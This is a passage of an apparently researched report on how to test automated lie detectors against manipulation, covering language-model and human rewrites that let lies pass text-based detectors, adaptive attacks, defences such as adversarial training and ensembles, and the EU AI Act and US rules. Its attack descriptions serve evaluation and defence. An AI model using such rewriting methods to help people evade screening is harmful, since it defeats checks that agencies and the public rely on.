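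Checks of this kind need human judges. Bethany and colleagues calibrated their automatic checks against people's ratings of 200 pairs of texts, but did not have people rate the successful rewrites. In a test of a lie detector, judges who do not know the detector's verdicts should compare each rewrite with its original and confirm that it still contains the false claim that matters. Similarly, a physical countermeasure should count only if the person can carry it out at the kiosk without an attendant noticing.

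Test attacks should also reach the detector the way real attacks would. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, sent altered spam from a new SIM card to real phones and used only changes that survived delivery. Testers should take the same care with lie detectors, because an attack that works in a video file may work much less well on a real face, as the pulse experiments showed.

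The test should include human attackers because they find different weaknesses than automated ones do. If Pfründer and colleagues had used only Llama, they would have missed how often people can make true stories look false. They also cite earlier experiments in which people and programs swapped words to fool software that classified opinions. When researchers enforced rules about meaning and grammar, a much smaller share of the programs' changes was valid, while people's changes were more often valid.

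Some of the attackers used in testing should know how the defence works. Generic rewrites barely affected the word-counting detector of Kleinberg and colleagues, so it would have looked robust if they had not also tested a tailored rewrite. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) reports even larger gaps for language models. Attackers who adapted to the defence they faced got past a range of recent defences more than 90 percent of the time, although the reported success rates for fixed sets of attacks had been near zero.

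The independent expert should therefore receive the software, not just a description of it. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that try to break image-recognition defences, can supply the defence's source code, a working version of it, 1,000 images and the limit on how much each image may be changed. In early experiments, adding the research paper that described the defence did not help the attacking models and sometimes hindered them.

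### Why surviving known attacks proves little

The rule of three works for false alarms because testers can draw truthful travellers at random from the people who will use the checkpoint. They cannot sample future attacks this way, because attackers look for whatever works, including methods that did not exist when the test took place. After 300 failed attacks of one kind, testers can estimate how often that kind will succeed, but not how often a different kind will.

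Testers cannot try every possible rewording of a statement. Suppose a statement has 50 words that a writer could replace, each with three suitable synonyms. Each word then has four options, including the original, so there are 4⁵⁰ versions, or about 10³⁰. A test with 10,000 attempts examines almost none of them. Finding one valid version that reverses the verdict proves that the statement is vulnerable, but such a version may still exist after 10,000 failed attempts.

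Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, make the same point mathematically for image classifiers. Let δ* be the size of the smallest input change that reverses a verdict. An attack that succeeds with a change of size D shows that δ* is at most D, but a better attack might succeed with a smaller one. Measured robustness is therefore an upper limit on true robustness. A good score may come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and testing with a fixed set of attacks cannot show which.

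In the experiment by Bethany and colleagues, older word-swapping programs succeeded against the modern fact-checkers at most 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 20 to 40 percent for the language models. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the older programs need confidence scores and their attacks had to be worked out on substitute systems. But a tester who had only those programs would have concluded that the fact-checkers were robust.

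Testers can combine different attacks and keep the most successful result for each statement. Scionis and colleagues found that larger query budgets brought such combinations closer to the strongest result their whole collection of attacks could achieve. Testers can also withhold an entire family of attacks from developers while they build their defences. Both methods give a more realistic estimate of robustness, but neither rules out a better attack.

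Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee, for example that replacing up to three words cannot reverse a verdict. Such a guarantee covers even unknown attacks if they stay within the stated limit, but it does not cover a liar who rewrites the whole statement.

### What to report

The main result should be sensitivity under attack at a fixed false positive rate. Testers should set the threshold beforehand, using truthful people who take no part in the rest of the test, and then keep it fixed. Otherwise a vendor could restore the sensitivity lost to an attack by flagging more honest people.

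The next table uses the bell-curve model described earlier for a detector with 75 percent accuracy. The attack lowers every liar's score by 0.67 standard deviations.

| False positive rate fixed at | Liars caught without an attack | Liars caught under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 50% |
| 5% | 38% | 17% |
| 1% | 16% | 5% |

This detector can catch 75 percent of liars, and it can operate with a false positive rate of 1 percent, but no single threshold achieves both. A sales brochure could truthfully include both figures without mentioning that they require different thresholds.

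Tests should report attack success separately for lies that pass as true and truths that come out as lies. Llama's attacks in the 2026 experiment succeeded 54 percent of the time overall, but almost never made a truth come out as a lie. The success rate for lies matters most to an agency worried about smugglers, while the rate for truths matters most to a traveller whom an interpreter or a hostile insider could harm.

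Testers should also show how the result changes with the number of attempts, which greatly affected Llama's success with lies. A single figure can misrank competing products, because one may do better against small changes and another against large ones. When Scionis and colleagues varied the permitted change to an image, all ten models in one ranking moved by at least two places. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) adds that comparisons are fair only if the attackers have similar computing budgets.

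Testers should report results for the worst group alongside the average, and note that chance alone can make one group look worse than the others. Suppose a detector flags 25 percent of truthful people in every group, and testers examine 100 truthful people in each of ten groups. The highest measured rate will typically be about 32 percent. Testers should therefore test new people from the worst group before concluding that the detector treats that group differently.

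### Testing officers and software together

A detector can pass all these tests and still fail to improve decisions. Loconte and colleagues cite experiments in which people made an accurate model's results worse by overruling it, and others in which people relied on a model too much. They ask how people and software should share the work, but do not describe a trial that would answer this.

One design would randomly assign interviews to four groups. In the first, officers work alone. In the second, they see the software's verdict. In the third, they also see the verdict, but the liars have prepared to fool the software. In the fourth, officers see random flags, at the same rate as the real ones, without knowing they are random. If the second and fourth groups make equally good decisions, the software's verdicts add nothing. The third group shows whether officers become less suspicious of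 liars whom the software has wrongly cleared.

Officers working without the software should have the same total time per traveller as officers using it, so that the comparison accounts for any time the software saves or adds. An agency might find that a longer conversation with an officer is worth more than a kiosk.

Such a trial needs about 1,530 interviews in each group being compared to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 55 to 60 percent. It needs more if each officer conducts many interviews, because decisions by the same officer resemble each other.

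The test must not lead officers to expect that half the people they meet are lying, as judges in laboratory studies do. An agency could send actors with false stories through a working checkpoint, among ordinary travellers who have agreed to take part. Officers would then face close to the normal proportion of liars, and the agency would know for certain that the actors were lying. If one traveller in 50 was an actor, a test with 290 actors would require 14,500 interviews. That is expensive, but a busy crossing handles many more people, and the software would affect all of them.

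### Defences and what they cost

Adversarial training is the most direct defence. Developers attack their own detector, add the successful attacks to the training data with the correct labels, and retrain the detector. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) reports results for software that recognises AI-written text. The success rate of a paraphrasing attack fell from 10.8 to 3.45 percent as the developers allowed the attacker more attempts during training, but the extra attempts made training slower and more expensive.

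In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), training on paraphrases brought weak and inconsistent gains, and sometimes made models more vulnerable to other attacks. In the competition described in *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), paraphrases and synonym swaps remained among the hardest attacks to defend against, even though teams had the code that generated the attacks. Salman and colleagues tested spam filters on whole families of attacks left out of training. Adversarial training protected the filters almost completely against changes similar to those in training, but much less against different kinds, such as replacing letters with lookalikes from another alphabet.

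If developers train a lie detector on lies rewritten by a language model but leave true statements unchanged, the detector can learn to associate the language model's style with deceit. It would then catch rewritten lies in the laboratory but also flag honest applicants who had used the same software to correct their English. Developers need to rewrite true statements as well, which stops the detector from relying on this style but makes the task harder.

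An ensemble, a group of detectors that vote, can help because a text that fools one model may not fool another, especially if they split words into pieces differently. For spam, Salman and colleagues found that ensembles gave the best protection when a minority of the models was enough to flag a message, and that majority voting was fragile. The 2021 experiments on deceptive tweets had favoured ensembles that used majority voting, but they tested simpler attacks.

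The minority rule increases false alarms. If three independent detectors each flag 10 percent of truthful people and one vote is enough, they flag 27 percent between them. Salman and colleagues accept the increase for advertising but recommend other settings for bank messages, where a false alarm does more harm. A border interview is closer to the bank case. Ensembles of lie detectors may also share weaknesses, because developers often train them on the same few datasets. An attacker with a copy of the whole ensemble can also look for wording that none of the detectors flags.

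Another defence changes the input before the detector scores it. Bethany and colleagues had a language model simplify each claim, because successful rewrites had often made the claims more complex.

| Fact-checking system | Attack success without simplification | With simplification |
|---|---|---|
| ClaimBuster | 97.0% | 58.3% |
| Verifact | 40.3% | 20.8% |
| ICL | 30.4% | 10.6% |
| Perplexity | 20.0% | 10.4% |

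The drop is large, but an attacker who knew about the simplifier could look for rewrites that still work after simplification, and Bethany and colleagues leave a fuller evaluation to future work. The method may also work poorly with lie detectors. A fact-checker can still compare a simplified claim with outside evidence, but most text-based lie detectors judge the wording itself. Llama's plain paraphrases often disguised lies, so a simplifier might do the same even when the liar hasn't tried to evade detection.

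Limiting the number of attempts is easy but only partly effective. In the fact-checking experiment, the attackers achieved 60 to 75 percent of their eventual success within four attempts. A limit also does nothing against a group with its own copy of the detector.

Unpredictable questions would make it harder to prepare a false account. A traveller can memorise a story about a business trip but may struggle to describe the route from the hotel to the office. Such questions would suit interviews better than application forms, and the answers might contain details that an officer could check. However, every new question would need its own validity test, and honest people can also be slow to answer an odd question, particularly in a second language. The rewriting experiments did not test this defence, so an agency would need to let attackers practise with similar questions and see how much of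 the benefit remained.

Finally, an agency could try to detect whether a statement has been reworded. Pfründer and colleagues trained two simple classifiers to distinguish original stories from versions that people or Llama had reworded, and tested the classifiers on 200 texts.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Rewritten texts recognised | Original texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80% | 78% | 19% |
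| Random forest | 81% | 90% | 29% |

The team built these classifiers after the attacks had ended, so no attacker had a chance to evade them. The classifiers also detect rewriting rather than lying. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a visa, 100 of them lie and reword their statements, and 30 percent of the honest applicants use a writing aid. If the logistic regression performed as it did in the experiment, it would flag 78 liars and about 3,630 honest people, nearly two-thirds of whom had used an aid. Only about 2 percent of the flagged applicants would be lying. Penalising people for using writing aids would most affect those who write in a foreign language. An agency that needs applicants' own words could ask them to write a short statement at a supervised desk, where they couldn't use software, so it wouldn't have to treat software use as suspicious.

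### Why robustness cannot replace validity

A lie detector can be robust without detecting lies, so testing should measure accuracy as well as robustness. For example, a machine that flags everyone whose passport number ends in 7 would give the same verdict regardless of translation, lighting, fatigue or how answers are reworded. Unless somebody altered the passport number, no attack could get a flagged liar cleared or a cleared truthful person flagged. But the machine would flag about a tenth of liars and a tenth of truthful people, so its verdicts would not help an officer tell them apart.

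Good results in attack tests therefore cannot make up for a detector's failure at the first step. A liar can always choose not to attack, so at a fixed false positive rate, sensitivity against the strongest attack cannot exceed sensitivity without one. If a detector flags 25 percent of liars and 25 percent of truthful people on unaltered input, no defence that leaves those verdicts unchanged can make it useful. Developers can improve validity only by finding a better signal or better training data.

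Detectors that perform close to chance on unfamiliar people have almost no accuracy for an attacker to reduce, which is a serious objection to spending much effort on the robustness of present systems. Making them more robust could even be harmful if an agency took a certificate of robustness as evidence that they detect lies. The objection is weaker for text models that reach 70 to 75 percent accuracy in careful tests, because they have some accuracy to protect.

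### The case for limited use

Loconte and colleagues argue that such models are still the best available alternative to people's unaided judgement. They suggest that software could count meaningful features of a statement, such as checkable details, instead of giving a verdict. An officer might learn that a traveller had described the hotel in detail but said almost nothing about the meeting, and then ask about it.

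An honest person whom the software wrongly flagged would then usually have to answer only one more question. The officer could check the answer against a calendar entry or with a phone call, and would base the final decision on that check and not on a score. A liar who reworded a statement to avoid the question would have to add details about the meeting, which the officer could also check.

The weakness of this proposal is that an officer who knows the software chose the topic may treat an awkward answer as confirmation of deception and skip questions about everything else. The agency could reduce the risk by hiding the score, asking some of the questions in every interview regardless of the software's output, and forbidding refusals based only on the software's prompt.

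The agency could also test whether the software's prompts help expose lies. In half of the interviews, the software would choose the extra question, and in the other half, the question would be picked at random from the same list. The officer would not know which method was used. If random questions exposed a confirmed lie in 2 percent of interviews and the software's choices did so in 3 percent, about 3,800 interviews in each half would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the software's questions did no better than random ones, the agency could keep asking extra questions and drop the detector.

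## What laws and technical standards require

From 2 December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require anyone who supplies an automated lie detector to police or border agencies in the European Union to document how accurate it is and how well it resists manipulation, but the Act sets no minimum for either. In the United States, the main statute on lie detectors restricts private employers and exempts the government. Technical standards describe how to classify attacks on software or test face scanners against masks, but they were not written for lie detection.

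### How the AI Act classifies lie detectors

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, bans a few uses of AI and attaches conditions to others. It places the strictest conditions on "high-risk" systems, many of which it lists in Annex III. The list includes polygraphs "or similar tools" used in law enforcement (point 6(b)) and in migration, asylum and border control (point 7(a)).

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret "similar tools" broadly to include voice stress analysis, eye tracking, brain imaging, and software that interprets micro-expressions, body language or speech. One example is a system that analyses a traveller's words and behaviour during a second interview at an airport and gives the officer a "supplementary credibility indicator". AVATAR and iBorderCtrl would both fit this interpretation.

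A lie detector that scores only written statements would probably count as high-risk under at least one entry. It fits less neatly with the Commission's description of border lie detectors, which says they generally analyse physiological, behavioural or biometric signals. But point 7(c) covers software that helps officials assess asylum, visa and residence applications, and the Commission's examples include judging whether a personal story is plausible. Point 6(c) covers police software that assesses the reliability of evidence, including the credibility of witnesses.

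Software that only transcribes or translates an interview does not count as a lie detector, but Pfründer and colleagues warned that transcription or translation could reverse a text-based detector's result. The draft guidelines partly address this problem by treating several AI systems as one if their joint output influences a decision about a person. A translator built into a lie detector would therefore probably be part of the high-risk system. An agency that first ran the interview through an ordinary translation program could more easily argue that the program and the detector were separate systems.

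Under the EU AI Act, an automated lie detector is still high-risk if an officer makes the final decision, which is the arrangement iBorderCtrl's developers proposed. The European Commission reasons that officers may rely too heavily on the output. The Act exempts some preparatory tasks, such as removing noise from a recording, but not credibility scoring.

High-risk status under the AI Act also does not make a lie detector legal to use. An agency still has to comply with data-protection law, fundamental rights, and EU rules on asylum, visas and borders. A detector that meets all of the Act's requirements could still be unlawful at a checkpoint if no other law allows officers to use it.

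The Commission published the guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the consultation would run until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. Even the final version will not bind the courts. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

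### What the Act bans

The AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety uses, as the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains. The ban does not cover lie detectors used in border checks or police interviews with suspects. In its draft guidelines, the Commission expects border tools that analyse micro-expressions or voice stress to be high-risk, not prohibited.

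The workplace ban could still affect vetting. A police force that filmed its own staff and inferred fear from their faces would be using emotion recognition at work. A detector that computed a deception score directly from facial measurements would be a harder case, because its developer could argue that it never inferred an emotion.

Other bans could apply at borders, depending on what a system does. The European Commission says a tool that claims to predict "criminal intent" from gaze or speech may violate the ban on predicting crimes solely from profiling or personality traits. A general trustworthiness score that officials applied to a migrant over time and in different settings could be prohibited social scoring. The Act also prohibits systems that exploit a person's vulnerability to distort their behaviour in a seriously harmful way, but the Commission does not think a tool breaks that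 rule merely by misreading stress or cultural differences. A frightened asylum seeker whom the software wrongly flags would have to rely instead on the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. An intelligence service in an EU country could therefore use a lie detector to vet its own officers without following the Act. A European equivalent of the Pentagon's polygraph project might also be exempt. If border police used the intelligence service's detector on travellers, the Act would apply.

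### What counts as accurate and robust enough

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. In the instructions for use, providers (a system's developers or suppliers) must state its accuracy and how they measured it, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Article 15 sets no numerical threshold, but it requires the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page.

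The provider of the detector in the worked examples could honestly report that it catches 75 percent of liars normally but only 50 percent under attack, and Article 15 would not determine whether that was good enough. An assessor might accept the detector because officers do no better unaided, or reject it because a quarter of honest travellers would face a second interview. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe known circumstances that could affect accuracy, so a provider who knew about the attack would struggle to justify leaving it out.

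Article 15 treats accidents and attacks separately. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people. This probably covers a change of lighting or an unclear answer. Paragraph 5, which the consultancy DATUREX reproduces, requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against inputs designed to make the model err and tampering with its training data.

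It is unclear whether "unauthorised third parties" includes the people being examined. The phrase clearly covers a hacker who edits a recording, but a traveller who rewords a visa statement is providing input that the agency invited. However, a statement rewritten to fool the detector fits the description of an input designed to make the model err, and it would be odd to exclude the person with the strongest reason to write one. An employee who changes a threshold to favour an accomplice is a similar case, because the agency authorised that person to use the system but not for that purpose.

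*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and tries to connect their legal terms with the terms used in machine-learning research. Otherwise, a provider and a regulator could agree that a detector must be "robust" but test it against different things.

The European Union's 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, treats a high-risk system as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it satisfies certain conditions in a separate law on the security of digital products. A lie detector that satisfies those conditions must still meet the requirements for accuracy and robustness.

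### Who checks the detector

For most systems in Annex III, including lie detectors under points 6 and 7, providers check their own compliance through a procedure called internal control. The provider reviews its quality management and technical documents, then declares that the system meets the requirements. If iBorderCtrl had gone through this procedure, its developers could have assessed their own test on 32 people. National authorities can still investigate a system once it is on the market.

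Providers of biometric systems listed in point 1 of the EU AI Act's Annex III, which include emotion recognition, need an outside assessment unless they have fully applied suitable official standards, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.43*. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the national market surveillance authority carries out that assessment.

The difference gives vendors an incentive to describe their products as detecting deception rather than emotion. The Commission notes that a lie detector may also recognise emotions, because it can use fear as a sign of deception. A vendor that advertises that its camera detects fear would probably need an outside assessment, while a competitor that uses the same measurements but claims only to detect deception might assess its own product. The amended Act's list of specialist codes for outside assessors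 includes one for emotion recognition but none for polygraphs.

The public will learn little from these checks. Providers must register high-risk systems in an EU database, but systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a non-public section. Anyone seeking the error rates might face the kind of dispute Breyer had over iBorderCtrl.

Travellers have somewhat stronger rights. Agencies must generally tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, and people can ask for an explanation if the decision seriously affects them. These rights may not help someone who was flagged but only questioned further. A separate duty to inform people about emotion recognition has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency*, although the Act exempts some lawful uses in criminal investigations.

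### Why the rules do not apply until 2027

The requirements for systems in Annex III were due to apply from August 2026, but the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. Under the amendment, if a border agency starts using a lie detector before that date and does not significantly change its design, the provider and the agency have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A detector installed in November 2027 could therefore run for more than two and a half years before it had to meet Article 15.

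European standards bodies write "harmonised standards" at the European Commission's request. Under the law, a provider who follows these standards is presumed to have met the corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on how a provider manages quality, and the rest were still in development.

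A future general standard might leave much undecided for lie detectors. It could require providers to define an attack, run it and report the result, but someone would still have to decide how many liars a border detector may miss. The standard would also have to address how testers establish who lied, which is harder than establishing the correct answer for most other high-risk systems.

### US rules for employers and agencies

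The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 prohibits most private employers in the United States from requiring or requesting lie detector tests. Its definition of a lie detector includes voice stress analysers and any "similar device" used to give an opinion about someone's honesty. EyeDetect would most likely qualify. Software that only analyses an applicant's written answers is less certain to count as a device.

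The statute exempts some security firms, drug companies and investigations of specific losses, but only for polygraphs. An employer who suspects an employee of theft might be able to request a polygraph under strict conditions, but could not use a camera-based detector.

The statute exempts federal, state and local governments. It also lets the federal government use any type of lie detector on certain contractors and consultants in intelligence and defence work. It therefore does not limit the Pentagon's plans to vet staff, and it does not protect travellers because it covers only employment.

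In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI. It defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply and allows them to waive individual requirements if they document the reasons.

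A border lie detector's status as high-impact AI may depend on how the agency uses its results. If an agency refused someone a trusted-traveller card mainly because of a high score, the rules should apply. If officers used the score only to choose travellers for a second interview, the agency could argue that the officer's questions were the main basis for any later decision. The memorandum sets no accuracy level. It excludes AI used in national-security systems, so it may not cover some systems for vetting intelligence staff.

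### What a court would ask

In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court refused to admit a lie detection test based on blood pressure because scientists did not generally accept it. Some state courts still use this general acceptance standard.

Federal courts now decide whether to admit expert testimony under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) and Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Judges can consider whether anyone has tested a method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, what standards control its use, and whether experts accept it. Since December 2023, Rule 702 has explicitly required the party offering an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's criteria.

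Under this test, the developer of an automated lie detector might cite an error rate of 25 percent, but a judge could ask whether it was measured on volunteers or suspects, and whether any of them had tried to fool the software. A defendant has an obvious reason to try, so the error rate for people who don't try might not be the relevant one.

In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on polygraph evidence in military trials. An airman had wanted to use a polygraph result to support his claim that he had not knowingly taken drugs. The Court noted that scientists and courts disagreed about the polygraph's reliability. The decision allows such bans but does not require them, and some courts admit polygraph results under certain conditions.

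Machine-generated evidence could also be offered in court without a human expert to question. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a draft Rule 707 for public comment, which would apply the reliability requirements of Rule 702 to such evidence.

None of these rules controls what happens at the checkpoint. Officers at the US border can carry out routine searches without a warrant or any particular suspicion, and a prosecutor could present whatever they found in a suitcase without mentioning the lie detector's score. Courts would therefore not review the score when a flag led to evidence, or in the many cases where officers searched an honest traveller and found nothing.

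### Technical standards for attacks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its current taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in March 2025. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by when the attack takes place. A liar who rewords a statement to pass carries out an evasion attack, because the detector is already trained. An insider who relabels recordings before training carries out a poisoning attack.

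Testers could use these terms to specify who is attacking a detector and how, which would make results easier to compare. The taxonomy describes defences and their limits, but it is not a certification test because it doesn't set a score that a product has to reach.

ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, publish a series on the robustness of neural networks. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (2021) gives an overview of methods, and ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods, which prove mathematically that a network behaves in a certain way for every input within a specified range.

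A simple detector shows how such a proof works. Suppose it calculates a deception score from three measurements, a, b and c:

score = 0.5a − 0.3b + 0.2c.

If each measurement can change by at most 0.1, the score can change by at most 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.1. With a threshold of 0.6, someone who scores 0.75 will be flagged whatever the attacker does within that limit, but someone who scores 0.65 could be cleared. The calculations for neural networks have the same aim but are much harder.

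The proof depends on the limit of 0.1. Engineers can measure camera noise to set a sensible limit for it, but there is no agreed limit on how far a person can slow their breathing or reword a story.

### Why biometric tests do not transfer

Standards for face recognition come closer to a real attack test. ISO/IEC 30107-3 (2023) describes how to test whether a system detects a "presentation attack", such as a printed photograph or mask held in front of the camera. For each type of fake, testers calculate the share of attacks that the system mistakes for a genuine person. They also report how often the system rejects genuine people.

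Separate results for each type of attack matter because an average can hide a weakness. Suppose testers make 150 attempts with printed photographs and 150 with silicone masks. If the system accepts 3 photographs and 30 masks, its error rates are 2 and 20 percent. The average of 11 percent would understate how often masks succeed. The standard specifies how to measure these rates, but buyers and certification schemes set the pass mark.

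An attacker can also bypass the camera and feed a false video directly into the software. The European technical specification CEN/TS 18099 (2024) covers tests for this kind of injection attack. Such tests would be particularly useful for a system like iBorderCtrl, where travellers answered questions at home in front of their own webcams.

Both kinds of test could show that a live person is in front of the camera and that the video is genuine, which could help catch someone who wears a mask or edits their pulse out of the recording. But they cannot detect a countermeasure that a traveller performs with their own body, such as breathing slowly to appear calm, because the face and pulse are still genuine.

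The larger problem is that testers often have no ground truth against which to check a lie detector's verdict. With a face scanner, testers know that the mask they hold up is a fake, and officials can later check a passport match with fingerprints or other documents. Suppose 200 travellers admit they tried to influence a lie detector, and it clears 160 of them. Testers cannot calculate how many attacks succeeded unless they know which of the 160 were lying, and some may have been honest people trying to stay calm. If the question was whether a traveller planned to overstay a visa, it may not have had a true answer at the time of the interview, because people change their minds.

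Using the biometric method to test lie detectors would therefore require staged lies, as in the test protocol described earlier. It would remain unclear how well the results apply to people with more to lose.

### What evidence the rules would demand

None of these laws and standards sets a minimum accuracy for a lie detector under attack. Article 15 comes closest because it requires an appropriate level of accuracy and protection against manipulated inputs, but the standards that might make these requirements measurable were still unfinished in October 2026. The table lists the evidence a lie detector would reasonably need to meet each requirement, but no regulator has adopted this list.

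| Requirement | Evidence a lie detector would need | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, accuracy | Sensitivity and false positive rate for the people and questions at the checkpoint | No minimum accuracy |
| AI Act, robustness to errors | Share of verdicts that reverse when the camera, room or translator changes | No agreed test or limit |
| AI Act, manipulated inputs | Sensitivity under attack at a fixed false positive rate | **No agreed minimum accuracy under attack**; unclear whether travellers count as attackers |
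| AI Act, conformity check | Documents that show how the provider met each requirement | No outside assessment unless the detector also counts as a biometric system |
| US memorandum on high-impact AI | Tests before use, an impact assessment and continued monitoring | No minimum accuracy; national-security systems excluded |
| US evidence rules | Known error rates, independent review and controlled procedures | Apply in court, not to a flag at the border |
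| NIST taxonomy | A clear account of each attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities | No pass mark |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Proof that no change within a stated limit reverses a verdict | No agreed limit for behaviour or wording; does not show that verdicts are correct |
| Biometric attack tests | Error rates for each type of fake face or injected video | Do not cover a real person who lies or uses a countermeasure |
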